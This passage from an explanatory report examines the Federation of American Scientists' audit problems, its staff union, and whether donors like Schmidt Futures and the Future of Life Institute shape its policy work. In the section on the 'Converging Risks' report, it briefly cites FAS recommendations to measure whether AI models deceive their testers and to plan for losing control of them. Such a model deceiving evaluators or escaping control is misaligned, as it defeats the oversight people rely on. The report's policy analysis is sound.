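The material weakness concerned the $8.0 million error in FAS's FY2023 contributions, equal to 70% of the revenue FAS had reported for that year. A new finance team found the error in FY2024, after FAS had closed the FY2023 books and its previous auditors had checked them. The team entered the correction in the FY2024 accounts, but accounting rules require an organisation to correct the earlier year's figures. The new auditors, RSM, therefore had to audit FY2023 again.

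That extra work caused the second problem. FAS had until 31 March 2025 to file a federal form about the audit, but the government did not accept the filing until 4 June. The auditors did not question any of FAS's spending of federal money, and nothing in the findings suggests theft or misuse.

In its corrective plan, which ProcurementExpress reproduces, FAS stressed that its own managers had found the mistake and told the auditors. It said it had strengthened its controls during FY2024 and would start the next audit in October 2025. It also described the FY2024 result as "clean". This is compatible with the material weakness, because auditors can approve accounts while criticising the controls behind them.

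FAS's claim that the problem related "solely to FY23" is less convincing. The new team deserves credit for finding the error, but then corrected it in the wrong year. The auditors also wrote that FAS lacked proper controls for reporting on time.

The board may have had a gap in its own oversight then. Lodal was treasurer in FY2023, but the FY2024 return lists no treasurer. The audit and finance committee could still have supervised the accounts, and Elbech has since become treasurer.

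The FY2025 audit did not repeat either finding. ProcurementExpress lists no findings for that year and gives an acceptance date of 30 March 2026, one day before the deadline. The improvement held even though FAS had changed its finance chief again by then, with Baindu Conte-Harvey replacing Manizha Nabieva. Charity Navigator, using the FY2025 tax return, also credits FAS with an audit committee and a record-keeping policy, but marks it down for not posting its tax return on its website.

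### The staff union

Employees formed FAS's first union in June 2024 and asked management to recognise it. In its *Statement on Unionization Effort*, FAS said the organisers' principles appealed to its leadership and board, but it took extra time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced on 30 August that it had voluntarily recognised the union.

The first contract took almost two more years. According to the machinists' union IAM, negotiations began in January 2025 and produced a tentative two-year agreement in May 2026, which 25 of its members then ratified. Their work includes AI policy, nuclear weapons monitoring, wildfire and climate. Clara Langevin, a member of the negotiating committee, had co-written the introduction to the AI safety fellows' policy memos.

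The contract requires FAS to have just cause before it disciplines or dismisses a covered employee, and it creates a formal grievance procedure. Both could protect someone who raises concerns about a donor or the accounts. It is unclear whether FAS also has a whistleblower policy, because Charity Navigator's rating does not cover whether it has one. Under the contract, employees who leave keep some rights to use work they created at FAS. The terms IAM has published do not give staff a seat on the board or a vote on which grants FAS accepts.

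## Do donors shape the FAS policy agenda?

Donors have influenced which subjects FAS works on, but there is much less evidence that they have changed its recommendations. The argument over donor influence involves three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Donors pay for work FAS would do anyway | FAS was doing the work before the grant, or carried on after the money ran out |
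| Money decides which subjects FAS takes up | A subject arrives with a grant, matches the donor's own programme and ends with the grant |
| Money changes what FAS concludes | Drafts or emails show a donor altering a finding, or FAS reverses its position after a grant |

The first two can both be partly true of one grant, if FAS would have done the work on a smaller scale without it.

### How Schmidt's money reached federal agencies

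The best-documented dispute concerns Eric Schmidt, whose Schmidt Futures helped to pay for FAS fellows inside the Biden administration. Schmidt Futures could not have lent people to the government in this way itself. In an IPA assignment, the outside employer can be a university, a state or local government, a tribe or an eligible nonprofit. For-profit companies cannot take part, and Schmidt Futures is a limited liability company. The money went through FAS instead:

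1. Schmidt Futures gave money to FAS's Day One Project, which also had other donors.
2. FAS paid a fellow's salary, wholly or partly from donors' money.
3. FAS and a federal agency agreed on the fellow's duties, pay and supervision, and on how conflict-of-interest law applied.
4. The fellow worked at the agency while FAS went on paying the salary.

An agency can reimburse the outside employer for such assignments, as the Department of Agriculture later did under its agreement with FAS, so private donors are not essential. They matter when the agency wants the person but does not cover the cost.

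### The investigations of 2022

In March 2022 Alex Thompson of Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid at least two employees of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy through FAS. Rachel Wallace, the office's former general counsel, later filed a whistleblower complaint about possible conflicts of interest. In December Thompson reported that Schmidt had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials across the administration, again through FAS.

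Grassley (2023) recounted an August 2021 email, obtained by Politico, in which a White House science official wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. Aidinoff was to join the science office as an FAS fellow. He held the fellowship for six weeks and then became the office's acting chief of staff. Politico also reported that White House officials sometimes treated FAS and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable sources of money for jobs.

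*Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*, published in December 2022 by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog that investigates technology companies, counted at least 24 FAS fellows in federal posts and argued that many of the posts matched Schmidt's financial interests. The figure seems to combine the 22 fellows on FAS's public list with two whom FAS had removed, regardless of who funded them, and is not a count of the people Schmidt paid.

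The watchdog documented personal ties to Schmidt for only a minority of the fellows. John Whitmer, FAS's first Impact Fellow, advised Schmidt Futures and appeared elsewhere as a "Schmidt Impact Fellow". Jonathan Lipman worked for Schmidt Futures during his FAS fellowship at the General Services Administration. FAS took Lipman off its list between 23 and 29 March 2022, and Politico's first article came out on 28 March. The watchdog suspected FAS of concealment. The timing is consistent with that suspicion, but FAS later removed another fellow who had no known connection to Schmidt.

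Republican senator Chuck Grassley took up the matter in January 2023, writing to ten departments, agencies and offices, according to *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows*, a newsletter item from COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science. His letter to the White House science office gave it two weeks to provide the names and duties of all its IPA assignees, their assignment agreements and its communications with FAS and Schmidt Futures. COSSA doubted that the inquiry would get far while Democrats controlled the Senate.

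Grassley was concerned that Schmidt held stakes in companies such as Google and Rebellion Defense, a defence contractor working on AI, while helping to pay officials who dealt with technology. In his letter, Grassley relied heavily on Politico's reporting and did not identify any decision that a fellow made for Schmidt's benefit. The agencies' records would be better evidence, since the agreements were supposed to set out each fellow's goals and how conflict-of-interest law applied.

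### FAS's defence and its limits

FAS replied that more than 20 funders supported the work and none provided as much as 30% of the money. It said a firewall kept donors out of placement decisions and that agencies chose the fellows. Schmidt Futures described itself as one of 20 contributors. Schmidt's side and the White House denied improper influence.

The number of funders offers limited reassurance, because one donor can still give much more than an equal share. If 20 donors gave equally, each would provide 5%, so a donor giving just under 30% would provide almost six times that. A donor's share of the whole programme also doesn't show who paid for a particular post. Schmidt Futures could have provided a modest part of the total and still covered one fellow's entire salary.

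Aidinoff's case suggests that officials picked the person first and then looked for money, as FAS said. But the officials knew which donor was paying for which colleague, and a firewall that hid this from the donor would not have hidden it from them. Federal conflict-of-interest rules only partly address this problem, because they mainly cover an official's own finances and employer rather than the employer's donors.

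Even if donors had no say in individual placements, they could still choose which subjects to fund. A donor who pays for energy fellows but not housing fellows helps decide which departments get extra staff.

The firewall also may not have covered FAS's policy projects. The Tech Transparency Project found in FAS's 2021 annual report that Schmidt Futures funded a Day One initiative on how the Defense Department draws up its budget. FAS was to produce lists of possible members and staff for a commission on the subject. A donor with interests in defence technology was thus paying FAS to suggest people for public jobs. This is good evidence that funding determined one of the subjects FAS worked on, though it does not show that Schmidt Futures chose the names.

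### Where FAS's proposals matched Schmidt's interests

The closest match was a Day One proposal for a "Foundational Tech Fund". Congress would give it $5 billion a year for ten years to invest in technology through a nonprofit modelled on In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' venture fund. Louie's America's Frontier Fund, which Schmidt backed, was also modelled on In-Q-Tel.

The watchdog treats the similarity as a sign of Schmidt's influence, but Louie had run In-Q-Tel and was on FAS's board long before the Day One Project existed. The idea could have come from Louie, from Schmidt's staff or from someone else who admired In-Q-Tel. FAS had a problem in any of these cases, because it was asking for public money for the kind of fund its own chair later ran.

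Other matches are weaker. FAS placed a fellow at the federal immigration agency to work on immigration and AI, and the watchdog linked this to Schmidt's views on recruiting foreign talent. But Open Philanthropy funded FAS's work on high-skilled immigration in the same year, so Schmidt was not the only donor interested in the subject. Schmidt also invests in AI, biotechnology, energy and communications networks, so many technology proposals would benefit one of his investments even if he had no say in them.

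The personal connections are stronger evidence of donor influence than the investments. An article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, which the watchdog cites, credited Schmidt Futures with leading the effort to set up the Day One Project. Two Schmidt Futures executives, Tom Kalil and Kumar Garg, spoke at the launch. Garg is now FAS's incoming interim chair. Kalil also had an interview series on the project's website, and Schmidt Futures employees and fellows wrote some of the project's policy papers. Schmidt Futures therefore probably did more than fund work FAS would have done anyway. No one needed to change FAS's conclusions in those papers, because people close to the donor had written them.

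At least one idea linked to that circle lasted. Since 2020, FAS has promoted focused research organisations, which are teams that tackle a scientific problem too large for one laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. Adam Marblestone, who held fellowships at both Schmidt Futures and FAS, runs Convergent Research, which launches such teams. In 2025 FAS welcomed the Trump administration's support for the model, which had by then attracted over $100 million from philanthropy. The administration had no obvious reason to please Schmidt, so its support suggests that the idea had merits of its own.

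### What FLI paid for and what FAS concluded

Schmidt's critics worry about his investments. FLI could also want a particular answer from FAS, even without investments at stake, because it has a strong view of how dangerous AI is and campaigns on it.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) clearly influenced the subject of the FAS project it funded. FLI already had its own project, *AI Convergence*, on how AI interacts with nuclear, biological and cyber threats, and its grant paid FAS to study much the same topics. The FAS project closed after the grant ended.

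But FAS was interested in AI before that. In February 2024, seven months before it announced FLI's grant, it joined a government consortium on testing AI systems (Federation of American Scientists, *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium*, 2024). In June 2024 it published a proposal for a national system for reporting AI incidents. *Converging Risks*, the project's final report, repeats that proposal in its recommendations. FLI's money enlarged an existing interest and directed it towards catastrophic risk.

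FLI also took part in the work it funded. FAS describes the workshops as joint events and thanks FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, and two colleagues for their partnership throughout. FLI staff therefore had opportunities to influence the work, despite the disclaimer about the authors' views. At the launch, FAS quoted Aguirre calling the report a "clear-eyed map" of the threats, but his approval doesn't show whether FLI shaped the findings or FAS reached them alone.

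None of the recommendations in *Converging Risks* calls for a pause in advanced AI development, the policy for which FAS's donor FLI is best known. FAS wrote that the aim "cannot simply be to slow all AI capability" and that defensive uses should advance faster than offensive ones. This is only modest evidence of independence, because FLI called for the pause in 2023, never asked for a halt to all AI, and may not have wanted FAS to repeat the demand three years later.

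Much of the report would still please people who worry about advanced AI. FAS recommends tighter security for model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. It also wants the government to track how far AI is automating AI research, measure whether models deceive their testers, and plan for losing control of the models. For the riskiest capabilities, FAS suggests giving only trusted defenders access by default.

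The choice of subject may have affected these conclusions more than any request from FLI could. FAS conducts most of its analysis from two of the report's three views of AI and makes little use of the third, that AI is overhyped. FAS explains that questions of global risk are easiest to see from the first two. That is reasonable for a report on global risk, but FLI's grant had already set that subject. A donor who wanted to know whether companies exaggerate what AI can do might have received quite different recommendations from equally honest authors.

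### What FAS's other AI papers recommend

FAS's response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025, during FLI's grant, covered much more than catastrophic risk. FAS objected to removing diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and opposed blocking state AI laws while there was no federal standard. It had also advised the White House on how to speed up AI adoption, which would be surprising if it were repeating the views of FLI, which had called for a pause.

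AI companies currently either test their own models or choose the outside firm that does. In September 2026, FAS's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a federal body that would accredit and oversee the auditors who check companies' safety claims, and decide which auditor examines which model. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system but could no longer choose their own auditor.

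FLI and Open Philanthropy might well like this proposal, as might almost everyone else in the debate. Policymakers, industry leaders and advocates have called for independent assessments, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from fathomai, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in the same direction. When AI companies, their critics and members of both parties favour a policy, FAS's support for it is very weak evidence of donor influence.

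FAS has also published competing designs for similar work. Eleven days after the clearinghouse proposal, it published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), in which Mingyan Liu proposed giving part of the work to existing federally funded research centres. Liu's memo deals with the classified tests under a June 2026 executive order. Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps to set the tests and decides which models meet the threshold. Earlier in 2026, FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* had proposed a new laboratory at the Department of Commerce.

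A donor dictating policy would probably want a single design rather than three. But all three rest on the belief that government needs better ways to evaluate AI, and money can help spread such a belief. The third title also suggests that the administration influences FAS. FAS needs the administration to be receptive to its proposals, so it has reason to frame them in terms the administration already uses.

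Many of these papers come from people outside FAS. Liu is one of the AI safety fellows, and FAS labels fellows' memos as such. Nicholas P. Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh wrote the clearinghouse paper. Siegel Singh may be on FAS's staff, since *Converging Risks* thanks a "Caroline" on the FAS AI team. Outside authorship makes it harder for a donor to dictate a memo, but FAS still chooses who writes. It had more than 3,700 applicants for the second cohort of fellows, so it could have favoured people who already held a particular view without having to edit their work, though there is no evidence that it did.

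FAS is harder to compare with Open Philanthropy than with FLI, because Open Philanthropy mainly makes grants and its known grants to FAS were for biosecurity and immigration. FAS's recommendations on screening synthetic DNA orders fit Open Philanthropy's interest in biosecurity, but FAS worked on biological weapons long before those grants. Any effect Open Philanthropy had on FAS's AI papers would have to come from a grant that is not public or from the hope of a future one.

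Ties of this kind have become a political issue in Washington. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some outside evaluators of AI models have been attacked for their links to effective altruism, the charitable movement long associated with Open Philanthropy. FAS writes policy and does not test models, so a complaint about biased testing doesn't apply to it directly. That complaint would matter more if Congress adopted FAS's ideas on who should do the testing.

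### The argument for influence, premise by premise

Donors may influence FAS's agenda because it depends on restricted grants. If a donor can end a project by not renewing its grant, staff have a reason to keep that donor happy. However, FAS has dozens of donors, and the known AI grants are a small part of its income. This protects FAS as a whole more than individual teams, since an AI project with one funder still depends on that funder. Staff may also propose subjects they know attract money, without donors asking them to.

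The next premise is that donors have interests or beliefs that FAS's work could serve. This is true of Schmidt and FLI, but also of nearly every other donor, including those who fund education or wildfire research, so alone it shows only that a donor had a motive. Schmidt is a more serious case than FLI because he could have gained financially and his organisation supplied people and ideas as well as money.

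Critics also argue that the safeguards are weak. FAS's firewall, its conflict-of-interest policy, its disclosure of FLI's funding and the agencies' control over their own fellows do not determine which subjects FAS raises money for. FAS wants a neutral clearinghouse to assign auditors because it says companies should not choose who examines them, yet its own donors choose whom they fund and usually what work the money supports.

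These premises support the claim that money affects which subjects FAS works on. To show that donors also influence its conclusions, critics would need evidence that FAS changed a finding to suit a donor. The investigations of Schmidt did not produce such a case, and neither does a comparison of FLI's best-known demand with FAS's recommendations. Such influence would be hard to see from outside, though, because it would happen in drafts and private conversations.

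The best defence of project grants is that they pay for public work nobody else will fund. No company has much reason to count the world's nuclear warheads, and governments keep many of the numbers secret. Foundation money lets FAS publish estimates that anyone can use for free. FAS makes a similar case for its AI project, which brought together nuclear, biological and cyber specialists who usually work apart. The defence is strong for the warhead counts, which FAS has produced through many changes of donor. It is less complete for newer subjects, because FAS can't afford to do most of the public work that would be useful, and donors have a large say in what it chooses.
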